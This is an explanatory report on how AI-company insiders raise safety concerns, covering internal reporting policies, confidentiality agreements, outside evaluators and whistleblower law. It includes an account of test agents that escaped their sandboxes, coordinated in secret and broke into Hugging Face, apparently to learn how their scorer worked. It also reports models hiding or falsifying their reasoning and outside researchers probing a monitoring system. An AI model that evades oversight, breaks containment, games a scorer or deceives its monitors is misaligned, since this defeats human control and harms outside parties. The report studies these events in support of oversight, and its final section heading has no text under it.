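# How AI Company Insiders Raise Safety Concerns: National Security Officials, Public Advocacy and Whistleblower Protection

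## What AI insiders know and whom they can tell

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies are commonly called frontier developers, though each law on the subject sets its own threshold. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor of an AI company who knows things about its systems or conduct that outsiders do not. Insiders include researchers who train models, engineers who respond to security alerts, contractors who probe models for weaknesses before release, and former employees who remember test results.

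Insiders who come to think something is dangerous have to decide whom to tell. Some wrote memos to their managers or the board. Others talked to outside safety researchers, officials or reporters, signed open letters, or resigned and explained why in public. The setting has changed fast. In February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, the subject hardly registered in the White House and Congress. By mid-September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had left with a warning that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and the heads of rival companies were calling for slower development. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* traced those calls partly to the incident described below.

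### What insiders see

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, which testers found difficult or impossible to contain. The sources said some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or produced a misleading version of it. Monitors read this reasoning, the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers, to catch rule-breaking early, and they cannot rely on it if the model falsifies it. The sources are anonymous, and readers outside the companies cannot rerun the tests.

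Insiders also see security lapses. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could look up technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, Reuters via The Indian Express). Three said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sealed-off environments where researchers stress-test new models. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted code repositories and now conducts regular reviews. Without an inside source, outsiders tend to learn of such weaknesses only after someone has exploited them.

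Insiders also know why a company releases or delays a model, including which test results it considered and who objected, while outsiders have only the explanation the company chooses to give. Mills's sources described arguments over whether to keep the strongest models for internal use instead of releasing them, and whether to train new ones at all. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed training on a recent model to improve security.

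Officials are poorly placed to work this out themselves. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, a policy paper by advocacy groups, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) blamed the speed of progress, the opacity of the models, the shortage of technical staff in government, and distrust between Congress and Silicon Valley. Still, an insider's alarm is only evidence, not proof. Insiders disagree with each other. Some of Mills's sources thought the control problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Insiders can also fail to recognise a problem they are very close to, as happened at OpenAI in the early summer of 2026.

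### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using a set of tasks named ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and confined them to sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in the cloud. Each agent (one running copy of a model, working on one task) was supposed to work alone and without open internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that from 8 July agents got around both restrictions by exchanging messages through shared internal software and reaching the internet, and that between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share. No human had directed them to. OpenAI later gave access to two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood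 Research, another non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings that roughly 1,200 agents used the shared software as a message board, that they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July, found the connection the next day and announced it on 21 July.

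People at OpenAI had seen parts of this much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. When the shared software failed a week later, the leaders of the response did not realize that agents were communicating with one another, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

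The first observations were about six weeks old when the attack began. OpenAI says that people failed to recognise what they were seeing, not that managers buried a warning. But this account rests on OpenAI's word, because METR's inquiry, whose scope OpenAI set, did not cover the May events or the company's own investigation.

Further incidents came out over the following weeks, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and co-writers Alex Turner and Amber Scorah complained that OpenAI kept at least one of these incidents quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. The three are partisans (two of them support AI whistleblowers for a living), but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that disclosure had been slower than the company would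 have liked.

### Three kinds of concern

What an insider can do with a worry depends a good deal on which rule, if any, the company has broken.

The simplest case is a breach of law, such as deceiving investors. A regulator or prosecutor already has a rule to enforce, and ordinary whistleblower statutes exist for such reports.

A company may instead have broken its own published commitments. Frontier developers publish safety policies that describe the tests they will run and the precautions they will take as their models grow more capable. Breaking these commitments is not automatically illegal, so insiders have looked for a law that covers it. In July 2024 OpenAI employees filed a complaint that relied on securities law. According to Wilson and colleagues, part of the reasoning was that a company misleads its investors if it fails to keep its public safety commitments. They acknowledged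 that this reasoning would leave staff with nothing to report if their company had promised nothing, however dangerous its models were.

Some serious dangers break no rule, so whistleblower law may not protect the people who report them. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained of this gap in an open letter in June 2024, writing that whistleblower law concentrates on illegal activity and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An engineer who believes the next model will be able to fool its overseers may be describing the company's most serious problem and still have no violation to report. Legislators have begun to narrow the gap. California has passed an AI safety law since Wilson and colleagues wrote. A federal bill would also cover a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, but it was still pending in November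 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

A safety concern can develop into a possible legal violation. In late May, the OpenAI team saw an agent leave notes and get online when it should not have. That behavior is hard to match to any statute, though an employee might have argued that it fell short of the company's promises about containment. By the middle of July, agents had taken credentials from another company's servers and that company had gone to law enforcement, so an insider who waited for a clear violation would have spoken only after the harm had occurred.

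### The possible listeners

Wilson and colleagues sorted disclosures into three levels: to the employer, to government and to the public. In practice the choice is somewhat wider.

- Superiors, from a line manager up to the chief executive and the board, can halt a training run, postpone a release or close a security hole, and they can do it the same day.
- Outside evaluators such as METR can examine a model or an incident and publish a technical judgement of their own, but they cannot order a company to do anything.
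- National security officials, meaning people in the executive branch who work on defence, intelligence, homeland security or the security testing of AI, White House staff included, can put a warning in front of those who direct the government's response and may be able to press existing powers such as export controls into service.
- Legislators can question executives in public, demand documents and write new law, while regulators can investigate and penalise a company where existing law gives them authority.
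- The public can make a company's conduct expensive, by way of its customers, its recruits and the politicians who answer to voters.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argued that public pressure, which sounds like the weakest of these, has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort spent. Companies fear that their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. Wiblin is openly calling for more such pressure, so the claim is worth checking against particular cases.

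How much evaluators can learn depends on the access they get. METR's team had six days on OpenAI's premises and a list of seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the write-up. METR stood by its conclusions and praised the company's openness, but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting.

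In everyday use, a whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to anyone able to act on it. Legal definitions are narrower and vary by statute. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to California's law narrowed who is eligible. A disclosure is protected if a statute forbids the employer to punish the person for making it. Such punishment, whether dismissal, demotion or the loss of company shares, is called retaliation. State laws typically require reasonable cause to believe the allegation, so an honest mistake does not necessarily forfeit protection. But someone who is right about a danger can still be unprotected if they told the wrong recipient or if the danger broke no law.

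### Four questions to ask of every route

- Who can act on the information?
- What may the insider lawfully say?
- What record remains afterwards?
- What does the speaker risk?

The power to act on a warning is of little use to someone who does not understand it. The on-call staff at OpenAI who looked at the alert of 27 June could have recommended stopping the run, but they recommended continuing it. An outside expert might have read the same evidence correctly, but would have had no power to stop the run.

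What an insider may lawfully disclose depends on the recipient as well as the content. Most of what insiders know is confidential under their contracts, and some of it is a trade secret, which is roughly business information that gives a company an edge because rivals lack it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act has a whistleblower exemption that, according to Wilson and colleagues, covers disclosure to a lawyer, to government officials, or under seal in a legal complaint. It does not cover giving the same document to a journalist. Wilson and colleagues also noted that a finding of substantial risk may not be a trade secret even if the testing process behind it is, which gives insiders more freedom to speak than many assume. One AI employee, whose anonymous survey response they quoted, believed that going to the government would have breached a confidentiality agreement and did not know of any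 official channel.

A written record of a concern matters because disputes often arise much later, and a conversation leaves no such record. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo about his fear that China could infiltrate the company. Three years later, people could still tell Reuters the memo's title and that board members had received it. Dates can also help show whether a punishment was retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company attributed the dismissal to an unrelated accusation of discrimination, which she denies. The timing suggests retaliation but does not establish which account is true.

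Insiders who speak out can lose money, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity in 2024 when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it; the company backed down after press coverage. Insiders can also lose their jobs. In October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. OpenAI responded, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with speaking out. Another respondent to the anonymous survey did not expect to be dismissed for using official channels, but did expect subtle and indirect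 consequences, which are much harder to prove.

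## Raising a concern inside the company

Superiors are the obvious people to tell first, since they can act the same day. Most insiders in other industries also seem to raise concerns internally first. *AI Companies*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites a 2021 figure that about three quarters of the people who won awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first raised the matter inside their own organisation. AIWI is a non-profit that advises insiders, and one of its two leaders, Karl Koch, has criticised OpenAI for disclosing incidents slowly, so its assessments are those of a well-informed advocate.

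### What happens to a report at OpenAI

OpenAI's (2026) *Raising Concerns Policy*, issued on 12 January, is the fullest public description of how a frontier developer handles an internal report. It covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Under the policy, contractors should raise concerns with their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

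OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from reports of what it calls AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law, a regulation or a company policy, or creating a health and safety risk at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's models or products could harm customers, other people or society. An engineer can therefore file a report without identifying a violation, which most whistleblower statutes don't allow.

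Someone who suspects misconduct can tell a manager, Legal, HR, the security investigators, or Compliance, the team that oversees reported concerns. They can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports. The steps after that are fairly conventional:

1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to an investigation team.
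3. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with HR or similar staff, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with the appropriate manager.
5. The reporter gets an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and hears when the matter is closed.

In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, OpenAI may also follow up 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask the person who reported the problem whether anyone has punished them for it.

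Safety concerns get a lighter process. OpenAI prefers that staff raise them in ordinary research and launch discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context, but anyone can escalate one to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance and subject experts then check whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. They do not have to decide whether the model is dangerous. If the right people are deciding or have decided with enough information, Compliance can treat the matter as a business or policy decision and take no further action. Otherwise it can take the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on the risks of OpenAI's models) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

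OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance tells the person who raised the concern when the review is over, but the two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the policy's section on misconduct.

The label on a report can therefore affect how the company handles it. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the published policy under which it tests and safeguards its most capable models, as a safety concern, and intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who reports that colleagues skipped a required test may get an investigation if they skipped it on purpose, but only a review if they did not. The employee may have no way of knowing whether it was intentional.

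The Integrity Line has run since April 2024, according to OpenAI's (2026) announcement of the revised policy. The company says it cannot see the metadata that would identify an anonymous caller, and that it can send questions back through the line without learning who is answering. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, nonetheless gave OpenAI zero out of ten for anonymous two-way reporting. The score looks like a mistake, because the policy describes such a system. In practice, someone who reports anonymously may still be identifiable if only four people saw the test result in the report.

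AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. It judges that OpenAI at least partly met 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI made on the previous version, a three-page document from 2024. Several of AIWI's remaining complaints concern what happens when the company and the reporter disagree. The policy has no appeal procedure and no way for a dissatisfied reporter to go directly to the board's safety committee. It is also unclear how independent Compliance is of the executives whose decisions it may have to review.

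Sources differ on whether OpenAI staff have a channel to the board. OpenAI told the non-profit behind the index that staff could report to a board member or board committee, according to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). That may be why OpenAI received full marks in 2026 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. AIWI found no such channel in the new policy, and the policy's list of people to whom staff can report does not include the board. The list only gives examples, so the policy does not rule out writing to a director, but a concern raised through the Integrity Line reaches the board only if someone inside the company decides to send it there.

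### Who can stop a training run or a release

Under the policy, Compliance cannot stop anything itself and can only bring the concern to people who can. At OpenAI, those people are ultimately the executives, who can override the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end that arrangement. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives.

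Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the company's published policy on severe risks. Its one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", but names no committee or channel for staff. The framework also limits what an employee could report as a breach. Once a model is capable enough to give serious help with, say, a cyberattack, Google must show that its safeguards against misuse reduce the risk to an acceptable level before it releases the model outside the company. This requirement does not cover internal use or further development, so a researcher alarmed by how colleagues were using such a model internally might have no breach of this rule to report.

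Companies can also withdraw the promises that staff would cite. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. An employee who thinks training should stop can still argue the point on its merits, but the argument is harder to win without a written commitment to cite.

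In an emergency, the formal channels may be too slow to prevent harm. OpenAI's on-call staff examined an alert on 27 June 2026, 16 days before the Hugging Face break-in ended. A 30-day update would have arrived after the damage was done. The people who could have prevented it were the responders on duty and anyone they chose to contact.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alerting system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

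Anthropic has made public only the rules for its anonymous channel. When it first published them, AIWI stressed that they were not a complete whistleblowing policy, since the company handled other misconduct under unpublished policies. Staff report through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, and the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer will understand the allegation, but may also have approved the decision the employee is complaining about. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic five out of ten for having an impartial recipient and zero for having a separate channel for complaints about executives.

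Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, but Google's general code of conduct is public and forbids retaliation. The company told the Future of Life Institute that other internal policies cover breaches of its safety framework, pressure to suppress concerns, and credible safety concerns that don't involve a breach of a specific policy.

The table compares the three companies. The entries for OpenAI are based on the text of its policy. For the other two, the entries on deadlines, appeals and complaints about executives are based on the institute's 2026 scores, and Google's scores draw on the company's own survey answers.

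| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes, 13 pages | Yes, for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy only | No, apart from Google's code of conduct |
| Breaches of the safety framework | Reportable, usually as a safety concern | Reportable through a dedicated channel | Reportable, by the company's account |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way contact | Yes, with two-way contact | Yes, by the company's account |
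| Deadlines for a reply | Two business days and 30 days, for misconduct | None | None for acknowledgement, little on updates |
| Complaints about executives | No separate channel in the text | No separate channel | Separate channel |
| Appeal | None | None | Partial |

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that insiders had complained a few months earlier that the company's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require them to ask permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published their full whistleblowing policies. Meta said it was writing new procedures for reports about AI risk.

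The institute also scored the quality of the policies against 29 criteria. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of ten, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and no other company scored above 1.0. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much, particularly because Google earned some of its marks by describing documents that outsiders cannot check. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system in the bottom three. The institute gave Meta full marks for its written ban on retaliation but criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company. A good policy may make fair treatment more likely, but it is a weak predictor of how a company will treat the next person who complains.

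### Warnings that reached OpenAI's leaders

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 security memo reached OpenAI's board, the highest level inside the company. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He has also publicly linked his dismissal to the memo, but OpenAI has denied that his security concerns were the reason.

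Outsiders cannot judge whether the leak was the real reason or a pretext without knowing what was in the document and how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar drafts. It is also unclear what the memo achieved. No public account links a particular security improvement to it, and in 2026 people familiar with the company's practices were still describing lapses to reporters.

Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, describes a 29 October letter from members of Congress to OpenAI's Sam Altman. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's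 31 August reply to their earlier letter had not mentioned these warnings.

If this is accurate, it complicates OpenAI's explanation that its staff failed to recognise what they were seeing. The responders in June may well have misread the evidence, but the executives would have understood the general problem months earlier and decided to accept it. Constantin's readers get the account third-hand, and a warning about poor monitoring is not a prediction that agents will break into another company. Still, OpenAI has since provided some indirect support for the two employees. It said in late October that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. The company ran that test itself on an attack it already understood, so the figure probably overstates how well the monitors perform, but it suggests that closer monitoring could have given staff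 more time to respond.

It is unclear whether the two employees used the formal process, or whether it would have helped them. Compliance would have had to determine whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Executives who heard the warning and chose to move quickly could plausibly have met that test.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had objected to the launch of an "adult mode" and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI denied any connection and said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that her colleagues will draw their own conclusions from that. They are campaigning for stronger whistleblower law and do not present independent evidence about the discrimination claim. Her case still exposes a weakness in any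 internal system. OpenAI's policy treats a complaint of retaliation as a misconduct complaint, so the company's own staff investigate it and one of its managers helps decide the outcome.

OpenAI's follow-up call at 45 days may also come too early to detect much retaliation, since a poor performance review or a missed promotion could easily come later. The Future of Life Institute looked for companies that watch for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation and found none.

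### Why successes are hard to see

AI companies have delayed or paused work on safety grounds. Anthropic delayed training a recent model. According to the lawmakers' letter that Constantin describes, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Employees at both companies were arguing for restraint in the same period.

The public evidence does not show that those employees caused either decision. OpenAI had just had a serious breach and was facing questions from Congress, so it might have paused even if no employee had spoken up. Anthropic gave security as its reason and did not say who first raised the problem. Convincing evidence would be something like a dated objection, proof that the decision-maker read it, and a decision that changed afterwards, or perhaps a participant's account of the meeting.

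AIWI sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 version of its policy on raising concerns, and the next version addressed most of the points. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the critique arrived. The critique may still have influenced the new version, but AIWI cannot tell how much, even though it was in direct contact with the company's leadership.

Successful internal reports tend to stay out of public view. They are confidential, and an employee whose manager fixes the problem has little reason to call a journalist and probably has a contract that forbids it. If a report delays a release, the company may announce the delay as its own decision, or say nothing if it had not announced a date. If someone tightens a sandbox and prevents a test from going wrong, there is no incident to investigate. Employees who are dismissed, by contrast, have a grievance and more reason to speak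 publicly. The known cases are therefore a badly skewed sample and almost certainly make internal reporting look less effective than it is, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

The same caution applies to figures on retaliation. AIWI cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws, and warns that raising a concern internally may increase the risk to the whistleblower. But if most people report internally first, most retaliation cases will involve internal reports even if that route is no more dangerous than any other. Comparing the risks requires knowing how many people reported by each route without facing retaliation.

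Companies could supply much of the missing information without naming anyone by publishing the number of reports they receive, the share that led to a change, how long cases took and how many reporters later complained of retaliation. According to AIWI, none of the major AI companies does so, while 54% of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. All nine companies in the Future of Life Institute index scored zero for measuring whether their whistleblowing systems work.

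### Whether staff know and trust the channels

There appear to be no published figures on how many AI employees know about these channels or would trust them. The closest evidence comes from AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders at frontier developers, including contractors. AIWI concluded that "a large share" did not know of or understand their company's system, and that some suspected a report would be useless or even a trap. It gave no sample size or percentages. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews show that such doubts exist but not how common they are.

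One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey said, "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures", and added that asking about them directly felt uncomfortable. A former insider said that managers were automatically notified when an employee took the company's training on internal whistleblowing. If so, employees could attract attention by learning how to report a concern, before deciding whether to report one. Publishing the policy helps because staff can read it at home.

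Better data may come from a survey of AI insiders that AIWI has developed with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Future of Life Institute has also proposed that when companies survey their own staff anonymously, at least 70% should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company that met this benchmark would have a reason to publish the result.

AIWI recommends that insiders see an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious. It also quotes the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, which advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially where the company's legal department handles the reports. Company lawyers owe their duty to the company and need not tell the government what they hear. This advice is sensible for someone who has evidence of fraud and a few weeks to prepare a case. It fits less well when an agent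 is misbehaving in a test that is still running, because only the colleagues and managers the insider is told to avoid can switch it off.

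## Confidentiality rules and talking to outside safety researchers

Insiders who can't persuade their managers may want a second opinion from a safety researcher outside the company, who can often judge a technical worry better than an official or a journalist can. But the details that would make such a conversation useful are usually confidential, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 after investigating contact of this kind.

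### What binds an insider

The most common restriction is a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids sharing the company's confidential information. It usually still applies after the employee leaves, and it can cover test results, release plans and what people said in a meeting, as well as valuable secrets. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even when the criticism reveals nothing confidential. Former employees who signed only a non-disclosure agreement can say that they think the company is reckless, but they can't describe the test that convinced them.

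Trade-secret law can apply even without a contract. In the United States, a company can sue over the disclosure of a trade secret, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for theft. The law covers less than most confidentiality agreements do. It would normally protect the design of a new model, but not an employee's opinion that managers ignore warnings. It also applies only if the company has taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret. This gives companies a legal reason to pursue leaks, because a company that tolerates them may struggle to claim protection later. Statutes make exceptions for some reports to government.

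Employees also have money at stake. AI companies pay employees partly in shares, which usually vest, meaning that the employee earns them gradually over several years. People who resign or lose their jobs normally forfeit their unvested shares and keep their vested ones. OpenAI's old exit terms were so effective because they also put vested shares at risk.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, which he had already earned, when he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement in 2024. Sherry reported in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that staff who spoke out despite their wide-ranging confidentiality agreements also risked losing vested shares.

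A company can carry out a threat like this without a lawsuit. To enforce an ordinary confidentiality agreement, it has to go to court, often in public, and show that the former employee broke it. If it can cancel shares instead, the former employee has to find a lawyer to challenge the decision. The agreement also lasted for life, so anyone who signed it gave up the right to criticise future models as well as existing ones.

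According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Sam Altman wrote on X in August 2024, after OpenAI had backed down, that in May the company had removed both the clause that let it revoke stock options it had already granted and the clause that required silence. The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute* described the same post as confirming that OpenAI would remove the non-disparagement clause, which implies it had not yet done so. Both reports rely on Altman's word, and neither includes the text of a new contract.

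Staff seem to have gained some freedom to speak publicly. thezvi, who writes an AI newsletter, collected public posts from 2026 by OpenAI employees that the old exit terms would have barred former employees from writing. Tomek Korbak wrote, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Mikita Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% and named his employer in the same sentence. Neither post disclosed anything about a model. OpenAI dismissed both men that autumn, but said the reason was how they had handled information.

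Altman's change applied to rules on criticism and left confidentiality rules in place. Even the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, which Kokotajlo signed, accepted that companies could keep protecting trade secrets.

Little is publicly known about the contracts that staff at other frontier developers sign today. The Future of Life Institute has criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, so the practice did not end when OpenAI backed away from it. Insiders need to read their own contracts, including any separate exit or severance agreement, because a chief executive's social media post may not match what they signed.

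### From testing under secrecy to embedded evaluators

Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements too. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be called an audit. METR did all of that work under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the results to influence a release. If an employee had confided in an evaluator working on those terms, the evaluator could not have passed the warning on to anyone outside the company.

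Conditions for outside researchers improved slowly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They noted that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

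The Hugging Face break-in strengthened the case for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Evaluators had usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, for instance on whether the company's monitors cover every use and how its staff respond to an alert. Apollo Research, a lab that tests whether models work covertly against their developers, wanted to do embedded evaluation itself, but its argument still fits the incident, which began in an internal test.

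As a remedy, Apollo recommended embedded evaluators, outside safety researchers with nearly the same access as a company's employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in an essay in September 2026. Altman promptly called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea", according to an account Koch co-wrote a month later.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's access had begun. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

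For Anthropic's staff, the instructions about talking to METR matter more than the laptops. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, says the company encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (the risks of a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, an employee who wants to talk to an outsider has to ask permission or risk breaching the agreement. Anthropic has in effect given employees permission in advance to talk to METR's team about most subjects.

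The exclusion of model architecture could still limit these conversations. A model's architecture, or internal design, can affect how much of its reasoning appears in text people can read. An Anthropic employee could presumably tell METR that the next model's reasoning will be harder to follow, but explaining the design responsible would probably break the rules. One of Reuters' sources described this as a key sticking point in the negotiations, because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be what an evaluator needs to assess the risk.

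METR can publish more freely than it could in its early work. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Reuters reported earlier the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

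Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions. An employee who confides in an outside evaluator at the company should therefore know which agreement that person works under, since it determines whether the public could hear of the problem.

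Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this raises doubts about their independence.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

OpenAI first let outside researchers in for the Hugging Face inquiry. It initially invited METR's team on site for two days, and later invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was too much material to read in that time, so the team gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist on the team, later said these agents often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest, as its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the complaint about the agents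 came from Greenblatt.

In a second project, which was closer to embedding, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system, software meant to detect when an agent does something its developers did not intend. METR reported on 22 October that they had found "a number of novel vulnerabilities". METR had run a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, involving one person and only some of the company's systems.

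OpenAI redacted part of the results. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *三名被解雇的 OpenAI 安全研究员否认泄密，怀疑因推动 AI 透明度被针对* that OpenAI blacked out nearly half of the final report. IT之家 is a secondary source, but METR also said that OpenAI had redacted some findings. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses.

Some of these redactions are justified, because publishing ways to evade a monitor would help people evade it. But readers of the public version cannot tell whether a redaction hides a method of attack or an embarrassing failure, and an insider who knows cannot tell them without breaking confidentiality.

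### The October 2026 dismissals

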